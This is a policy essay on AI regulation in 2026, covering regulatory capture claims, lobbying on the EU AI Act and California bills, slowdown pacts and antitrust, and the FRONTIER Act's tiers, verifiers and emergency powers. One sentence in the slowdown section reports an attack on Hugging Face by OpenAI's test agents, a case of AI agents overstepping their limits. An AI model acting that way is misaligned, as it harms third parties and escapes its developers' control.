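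Controls on misuse can also make an emergency worse. A government that already had a list of large cloud customers, inspectors inside AI companies and the legal power to block a model could take over the industry within days, leaving courts and legislators less time to object than if it had to establish those powers first.

### Who can afford to run an open model

Open weights help prevent exclusive access to a model, but the model is of little use without chips to run it. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes about ten Nvidia H200 chips, so a university with 20 could run two copies, while a company with 100,000 could run 10,000. Each copy can serve many users at once, but the company would still have 5,000 times the university's capacity.

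That difference matters little for some purposes. One copy is enough for a researcher to check a model for hidden loyalties, or for a newspaper to analyse leaked documents without a developer's permission. It matters a great deal when the advantage comes from quantity, as in searching every government network for weaknesses or holding personal conversations with millions of voters. Publishing the weights would give the newspaper and the company the same model, but only the company could run enough copies to use it on a whole country at once.

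Howard, who wanted the most powerful models to be open, also warned of a society in which an elite few owned the computing power. People without chips can rent them, so open weights spread power more widely when many independent cloud companies compete. If identity checks and cautious chip suppliers leave only Amazon, Microsoft and Google renting out chips, those three companies could decide who runs an open model at scale, even though anyone could download it.

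## Accusations of regulatory capture and how to test them

Misuse controls might leave a few companies with great power even if nobody intended it. David Sacks and other critics go further and claim that leading developers ask for controls to shut out their rivals. The companies deny it. Both sides tend to argue about motives. Outsiders can't observe those, but they can check what a company asked for and what lawmakers then enacted.

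### What would count as evidence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad law that no company lobbied for therefore doesn't qualify. Testing an accusation requires asking what the company wanted, what lawmakers enacted, who bears the burden and whether the public is worse off.

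A financial interest alone is weak evidence that a company is seeking protection from competition, because a sincere company may also profit from a good rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking protection. If 80% of sincere companies and 90% of protection-seekers would support a profitable safety rule, the developer's support raises the probability that it is seeking protection only from 50% to 53%. If the rule would instead cost the developer money and exempt its small rivals, and 60% of sincere companies and 20% of protection-seekers would support it, the developer's support lowers that probability from 50% to 25%. Positions that go against a company's financial interest are therefore the most informative about its motives.

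In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and other organisations in the United States, Britain and the EU. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

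| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for research or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
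| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought developers did not yet have this aim because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds for OpenAI or Anthropic. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law because it would then have to spend little more to comply, while its competitors would have to catch up.

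Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study records the informed opinions of a small sample, so it is more useful for identifying channels of influence than for measuring their effects.

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, gives reasons to expect capture. *Law Proofing the Future* summarises them as the speed of change in AI, companies' far greater knowledge than regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Fast change gives lobbyists repeated chances to reshape the rules. Regulators who can't test a model themselves must rely on the company's account of it. Five rich companies can organise a campaign more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. These conditions make capture easier whether a company wants strict rules or weak ones.

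### Lobbying on the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an AI licensing agency. A month later Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules in Europe. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, the company had argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems, but the final law gave general-purpose models separate duties rather than putting them all in that category.

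OpenAI therefore got much of what it wanted on this point, though other companies and some governments wanted similar changes. Asking for licensing rules in Washington and lighter duties in Brussels is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company can favour strict rules for future models and oppose them for a current one. But Wei and colleagues found that many companies that publicly support regulation support it much less in private.

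Weak rules for the biggest developers can also hurt small firms. One interviewee worried that lobbyists would remove duties from the companies that build general-purpose models and leave them with the companies that use those models. A startup that uses OpenAI's model to screen job applicants would then be responsible for risks it can't inspect.

Smaller developers lobbied too. Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the French AI startup Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements. The exemption would have helped competition because Mistral was a challenger to OpenAI, but it could still have harmed the public if it had covered a dangerous model.

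Companies had far more access to officials than other groups. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023. In Washington that year, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, AIAL) identifies 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture, drawn from 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. This is good evidence that companies used many methods of influence, but the researchers chose moments when lobbying was likely to be in the news. Matching a pattern also doesn't show that a company changed the outcome.

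### California's two bills

SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that large developers always want strict regulation. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have spared most startups, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

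Anthropic first offered support only if lawmakers amended the bill. It objected to creating a new state agency and to penalising developers for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers made several of the changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup programme Y Combinator opposed it, as did many supporters of open-weight models, who feared liability for what others did with published weights.

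Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. If the veto harmed the public, the companies that lobbied against the bill fit the definition of capture better than Anthropic does. His veto letter does not show how much the lobbying influenced his decision.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, noting that it would write into law practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. This is close to the strategy the former staffer described. However, a company can use such a law against small competitors only if the law applies to them, and SB 53's main duties do not. The companies that had to adopt new practices were mostly other large companies. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat developers as complying with state rules if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

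| Law | What leading developers wanted | Result | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Separate duties for these models | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, and companies that supply or use AI for high-risk purposes |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic sought changes and then gave cautious support | Veto | Nobody |
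| SB 53 | Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count | Became law | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |

### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest campaign group in this dispute, Leading the Future, opposed the kind of state laws that Anthropic supported and called for a single national framework instead. Its main backers when it started in August 2025 included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

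In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supported candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised about six times that amount before the election year began. Meta funded its own groups to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

Wei and colleagues quote Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to oppose candidates who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". The firm invests in many AI startups, which would gain from avoiding compliance costs. Chip makers also benefit from fast development, because developers that train more models buy more chips. Several companies behind July's open-weights letter profit from open models. These interests don't make their objections wrong, but anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because the company might profit should discount its opponents' assurances for the same reason.

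The donations show what the donors wanted, but not that a legislator changed a vote to get money, since donors usually support candidates who already agree with them.

### The accusation in its own words

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance expressed the suspicion mildly, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a fair question, and the answer could be either.

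Sacks went further in October 2025, when he replied on X to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

The second charge is doubtful. Anthropic did support the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, as Amodei wrote in June 2026. But California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's main contribution to SB 1047 was to ask for weaker enforcement. Many groups that don't sell AI models also want strong rules. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, among others, signed ARI's September 2026 letter asking the Senate for binding standards.

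Sacks's third charge depends on who the laws cover. Within a week, Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The second point is sensible, but it applies only to startups that build products on Claude, such as an accounting tool, and not to those that threaten Anthropic by training competing models.

Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for small companies away from the frontier. Anthropic's proposals are mostly consistent with this:

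- The thresholds in its June 2026 framework exempt an ordinary startup but not a well-funded challenger.
- Its draft federal bill would let most releases go ahead without approval.
- Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny, relaying Politico, reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A challenger that crossed the threshold would have a new bill to pay, and all developers could look for a lenient evaluator.
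- The draft would override some state AI laws, which could spare Anthropic from following several sets of rules.

The last item is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his November essay, in which he wanted a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas". He also opposed any weakening of liability and thought that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted easy legal protection would be unlikely to ask for that.

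Amodei's reply is therefore right about small startups. It is weaker for the few companies that could overtake Anthropic, because Anthropic's proposals would give them the same duties as the leaders, although they have less revenue to pay for compliance.

Some critics make nearly the opposite accusation from Sacks's, that safety talk helps incumbents by keeping binding rules away. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can use their own safety and privacy techniques to influence the law. For example, a developer might cite its internal tests as a reason not to impose outside ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by companies, and that they strengthened the companies' ties with government.

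### Calls to slow the frontier

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI research at all the leading developers together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of the newer Thinking Machines.

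The employees wanted the ability to slow development and did not ask for an immediate slowdown or an exemption from antitrust law. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing the increasing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

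Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote more bluntly that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat".

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its terms. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, set out five principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Suppose the leader is 120 days ahead of a challenger and the waiting period is 75 days. If both have to wait after each new model, the challenger stays 120 days behind. If only a model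 that advances the whole frontier triggers the wait, the leader waits while the challenger keeps working, and the gap could shrink to 45 days.

Amodei's claim that pacing would slow the leaders is therefore true under both versions, but only the second helps challengers catch up. Under the first, a slowdown could protect the leader's income, because each of its models would stay the best on the market for longer.

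Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what such measures would achieve. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and wants a much stronger slowdown than Dario Amodei does.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
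|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every model improvement | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week training delay adds only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's voluntary steps are some evidence of sincerity, because its competitors didn't have to match them. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had given up more to take them.

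### Why an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to raise prices. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes such agreements illegal in the United States. Developers that jointly slow their research can gain from it even if they never discuss prices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each spend $12 billion a year on their next models. If only one halves its spending, it saves $6 billion but loses $10 billion in sales to the other three. If all four agree to halve their spending, each saves $6 billion and none loses customers to the others, but their customers wait longer for better models. The developers would profit from this agreement even if AI posed no danger.

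The same numbers also show why a sincere developer needs an agreement. Slowing down alone would cost it $4 billion a year and might not make the world safer, because its rivals would continue. Just Security calls this a collective-action problem and argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't cooperate on security or take enough time to vet their models.

That fear has some basis. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and courts could not revisit that choice. Agreements on technical standards have a better chance in court, since judges usually weigh their benefits to competition against the harm.

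In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' agreement to slow AI had reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together.

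*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public praise for a competitor's idea is weak evidence of a deal, because each company might have decided separately to slow down. A joint schedule for releases or research would be much stronger evidence.

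### What the Schiff-Banks bill allows

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption on 23 July, before Amodei's essay. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is narrower than its critics' use of the word "cartel" suggests. It would let developers and others share information in good faith about AI security risks, or coordinate their response to them. These risks include theft, distillation and misuse of American models by foreign adversaries, as well as attacks on AI systems.

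A company sued for cooperating could use the exemption as a defence, but would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. According to a summary by Schiff's office, companies would also have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. The bill would not protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or monopolisation, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

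A general slowdown would be hard to fit within these limits. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay all their models by three months, they would have to prove that the delay served only to address a covered risk. A shorter delay to repair a flaw that let hackers steal both companies' weights would be easier to defend.

The bill could most easily harm a competitor in cases of suspected distillation. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared a list of accounts that they suspected of copying their models, and all three closed those accounts. This could stop a covert copying operation, but it could also cut off an honest startup from the three strongest suppliers at once, much as a boycott would. PolicyRisk reports that the information that companies sent to the Justice Department would be exempt from public disclosure, so the startup might never learn why it had lost access.

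The bill's supporters include Google and the trade group SIIA, but also Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 1047, and an organisation that shares security warnings among hospitals. Google's policy chief welcomed the chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Such collaboration could be useful, though companies that jointly choose a benchmark can favour their own methods.

Developers later wanted more than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" and Hanley and Rao's description of the request as a "ruse" both apply more to this proposal than to the bill, because a broad exemption would let the companies with the most to gain decide how much competition to give up.

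Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. Some lawyers doubt that Congress needs to change the law. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing principles could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies would be a smaller step than an exemption and easier for officials to correct.

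Congress could also impose the waiting period by law and have an agency enforce it. Developers would then not need to agree on anything among themselves. They could still lobby over the terms, but outsiders could read the rule and challenge it in court.

### How the accusations hold up

The record supports the charge that leading developers have unusual influence over AI policy and use it for their own benefit. OpenAI sought lighter regulation in Europe, and three of the largest companies opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's requests on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, whatever its reasons. Critics are also right to be suspicious of the request for a broad antitrust exemption, because it would remove a check on the companies without putting a public authority in charge.

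The charge that incumbents as a group promote strict safety laws to crush startups is weak. Incumbents disagreed about the main bills, and the largest campaign group opposed state regulation. The state laws that passed put their heaviest duties on the incumbents. Sacks's accusation would be stronger if Anthropic had opposed the revenue thresholds or asked for costly duties on small developers, but it has done neither in its public proposals.

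Nobody can yet settle whether Anthropic's warnings are mainly sincere or mainly strategic, and they could be both. Private documents would help more than further speeches. Politico's copy of Anthropic's draft bill let outsiders compare its terms with the company's public promises, and Time's documents did the same for OpenAI. Records of what each company asked for in the talks on the White House's unpublished testing framework would show whether any tried to keep smaller rivals out.

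## Designs that limit entrenchment

Congress can reduce the advantage that a misuse control gives incumbents without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere. It can lower the cost for small developers, give excluded companies a way to get models and chips, make the regulator harder to capture, and limit what officials can do with their powers. Most of these designs weaken the control slightly. Other industries have already tried several of them.

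The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines many of these designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July with four co-sponsors, and it went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the July text, developers could release models without approval but would have to publish information and report incidents. The biggest developers would also have to hire an outside verifier, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model in an emergency.

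### Cost: lighter duties for smaller developers

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a developer can't easily avoid a tier by splitting its spending among subsidiaries.

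The table takes four invented developers through the July text. All the money figures are 36-month totals.

| Developer | Tier | Main duties | Could an emergency order stop its model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: 2 × 10^25 operations | None | None | No |
| Open-weight lab: 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million spending | Frontier | A public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | Yes |
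| Growing firm: 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Large | The same, plus a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration and regular reports on risks from internal use | Yes |
| Market leader: 10^27 operations, $30 billion revenue, $40 billion spending | Very large | All of the above, plus continuous assessment by a licensed verifier | Yes |

The startup does much better here than in Europe, where its model would exceed the AI Act's threshold and the startup would face the full duties. The growing firm does worse here than under California's law, which requires a safety framework only from developers with over $500 million in revenue, but it can probably afford the extra cost. If each yearly audit cost $2 million, three would take 10% of the firm's revenue but only 0.4% of what it spends on AI.

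A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argued that tying coverage to heavy research spending lets smaller innovators avoid federal red tape. But the upper tiers cover only developers with both high revenue and high spending. A lab with $5 billion from investors and no customers would therefore have the same light duties as the open-weight lab.

The 36-month period also favours fast-growing challengers. A company that earned $300 million, $1 billion and $3 billion in successive years would total $4.3 billion and would not yet need a verifier. That gives it time to build a compliance team, though its models may already be as dangerous as the leader's.

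The bill gives up the most safety in the case of the open-weight lab. The lab can publish its report on the same day as the weights, when it is too late to stop the release. The report has to include the risk assessments a developer carries out under its safety framework, but the bill doesn't require this lab to have a framework. So the lab could release a model more capable than any earlier open one, with a report that contains no risk assessment.

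**Free public testing** could fill that gap. A government institute would test a newcomer's first model at public expense and give the developer the results before release. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test models from the leading companies, and the British institute publishes testing software that anyone can use. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

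Free testing gives up little safety if the tests are as strict as those for large developers. Its main weakness is that an underfunded institute will have a long queue, which hurts newcomers most. The July text doesn't provide for free tests and authorises no new funding for the office that would run the system. The Great American AI Act draft, published seven weeks earlier, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. If a thorough test costs $2 million, a fifth of that $100 million would pay for tests of ten newcomers a year.

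### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

The July text would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons.

Allowing the Under Secretary to raise the compute threshold but not lower it protects small developers from one form of regulatory capture. If the Under Secretary could lower the threshold, OpenAI or Google could lobby for a reduction that extended costly duties to cheaper competitors. Under this rule, they would have to persuade Congress.

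But the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls over time. If it halves every eight months, the startup's 2 × 10^25 operations will be enough in about 19 months to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms when setting the thresholds. Such advances are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary couldn't lower these. A group could therefore train a model able to help design a pathogen and stay outside the law entirely, and the Secretary couldn't use an emergency order against the group.

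States couldn't have closed this gap either, because the July text would have stopped them from requiring an outside test of the startup's model. It barred states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, and it defined a developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the clause was aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

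Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues noted in December that the new version would no longer override stronger state laws.

If federal law let states set stricter rules, a state could cover cheap dangerous models even if the federal threshold stayed too high. Companies would also gain less from lobbying for a weak federal law, because they would still have to follow the stricter state laws. But a developer might have to comply with several sets of rules at once, which is easier for Google than for a startup. States can reduce that problem by exempting small companies, as California did.

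A narrower power to lower the threshold could also work. Congress could let the regulator extend one duty, such as a free test for biological risks, to smaller models after it published test results showing that models of that size had a catastrophic capability. Incumbents would gain little from such a rule because it would cost their competitors almost no money, though it could delay the release of a harmless model.

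### Exclusion: access rules and public computing

A company that lacks chips or access to the strongest models needs more than an exemption from paperwork. A developer or agency that decides who gets access to models could publish its criteria for trusted partners, give each rejected applicant a reason, and let someone who wasn't involved in the decision hear an appeal. De Mooy proposed reasons and appeals for government decisions, and Anthropic already publishes criteria for its security programme.

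Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify for data from large online platforms, using criteria in the law such as independence from commercial interests. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, and only on limited grounds, such as a serious risk to security. A similar system for AI would prevent a developer from turning away a researcher because she might embarrass it.

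Impostors can use published criteria to learn which documents to forge. Agencies can limit this risk by publishing the qualifications but keeping their fraud checks secret. A successful appeal may also give a dangerous tool to someone who will misuse it. For hacking tools, an appeals body could first grant a small amount of monitored access.

The July text contains no rules for choosing partners. Under it, the Secretary could also restrict access to a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", as the June directive did with foreigners. Only the developer could request a hearing on the order or apply to have it lifted, so a hospital that lost access would depend on the developer to argue its case.

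**Public computing** lets researchers use chips without renting them from a company that has invested in a competitor. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Britain has gone further with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100.

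Running at 40% of full speed, all of Isambard-AI would take about 54 days to perform 10^25 operations and a year and a half to perform 10^26, and other researchers couldn't use it in the meantime. A public computer of this size therefore won't produce a competitor to OpenAI, but it is large enough for researchers to examine open-weight models for hidden loyalties or repeat a developer's safety tests.

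Public computing can also make dangerous research easier, although its operator can check users and projects as a cloud company would. Public computing doesn't always make researchers independent of incumbents. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the American pilot, and a researcher who relies on donated credits may hesitate to criticise the donor. Public funding avoids this dependence on donors but gives officials influence over the research. Independent scientists can choose the projects instead of officials, as they do for many research grants.

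### Capture: private verifiers and who checks them

A regulator that depends on a few developers for its expertise is easy to capture. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the firms instead of every model.

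Competition could also make inspectors lenient, because the companies that choose them would prefer easy inspections. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

A verifier that cares only about money will be lenient if

fee × increase in the chance of keeping the client > chance of being caught × value of its licence

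If a developer pays a verifier $20 million and leniency raises the verifier's chance of keeping that client from 50% to 90%, leniency is worth $8 million. If verifiers caught being lenient lose a licence worth $100 million in future profits, the government would have to catch more than 8% of them to make leniency unprofitable. The temptation is greater in a small market. If only five developers needed verifiers, losing one client could ruin a verifier.

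Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm that wants to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could license the firm only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the firm was independent of the AI industry.

A very large developer would then choose an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a milder version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the answer was good enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish it with sensitive parts removed. If the IVO found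 an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

The IVO couldn't block a release itself. It would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. This test could favour popular products, because a model with a billion users has larger expected benefits than an equally dangerous model with few.

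The bill has several checks on the verifiers. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to confirm a verifier's findings, and would revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved models with inadequate protection. A verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were competitive and independent.

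However, people could sue an IVO over a catastrophe only for deaths or serious injuries that its wilful misconduct caused. Small firms might never enter the market without this protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also makes losing a licence the main penalty for careless work.

The duty to hire a verifier also wouldn't begin until the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with room for a client, and it could begin as much as a year after that. An administration could therefore delay the strictest duty in the bill indefinitely, without asking Congress, by never licensing one. Setting a deadline for the first licence, and having government testers do the verifier's work if the Under Secretary missed it, would remove this weakness.

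Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised the bill's auditing provisions and asked for further improvements in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That is partly wrong, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a serious safety incident. But the July text doesn't protect the employee from dismissal, and if employees are afraid to talk, a verifier may never find what their company hides.

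**Who chooses the auditor.** *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy for lenient auditing in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

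Congress could copy this design by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on the largest developers. A developer then could not reward a lenient verifier with more work. The method may work less well for AI, because particles are much easier to measure than the risk that a model will help build a weapon. Regular reassignment would also expose each developer's secrets to more people.

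**Expiry dates.** A rule that benefits incumbents can survive for decades because Congress has to act to remove it. An expiry date ends the rule unless Congress renews it. The testing programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would end after seven years. The ban on state laws in the Great American AI Act draft would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text narrowed that ban but gave it no end date.

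Expiry dates don't guarantee a serious review. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law from 2001, to expire in 2005, but it extended them repeatedly until they lapsed in March 2020. An unrelated dispute in Congress can also cause a useful protection to lapse. Each renewal gives the companies with the most lobbyists another chance to change the terms. An expiry date therefore suits a ban on state laws better than a duty to report stolen model weights.

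### Abuse by the state: limits on emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power against any frontier developer, including one that had released nothing. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk that the developer's model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An order under this power could stop training, release or internal use.

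| Step in the July text | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| The Secretary sends the order to congressional committees | 3 days |
| The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days |
| The Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days from the request |
| The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding | Lapses after 90 days |
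| The Secretary renews the final order with a new finding | Up to 90 days each time |

The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary could act first and explain why in writing. At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence and give the developer the information it had relied on.

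A developer could shorten a weak order by asking for a hearing on the first day. The Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it. The Secretary couldn't then repeat the provisional order without materially different facts.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The June restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order that lasted as long would have ended before Anthropic could bring a non-constitutional challenge. Anthropic would still have gained a hearing, and Congress would have received the order within three days.

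Once an order was final, a federal court in Washington would have to hear a challenge to it quickly. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Even a few months without sales could put a startup with one product out of business. The July text doesn't provide compensation for developers that win, which would reduce this danger but might also make officials too cautious.

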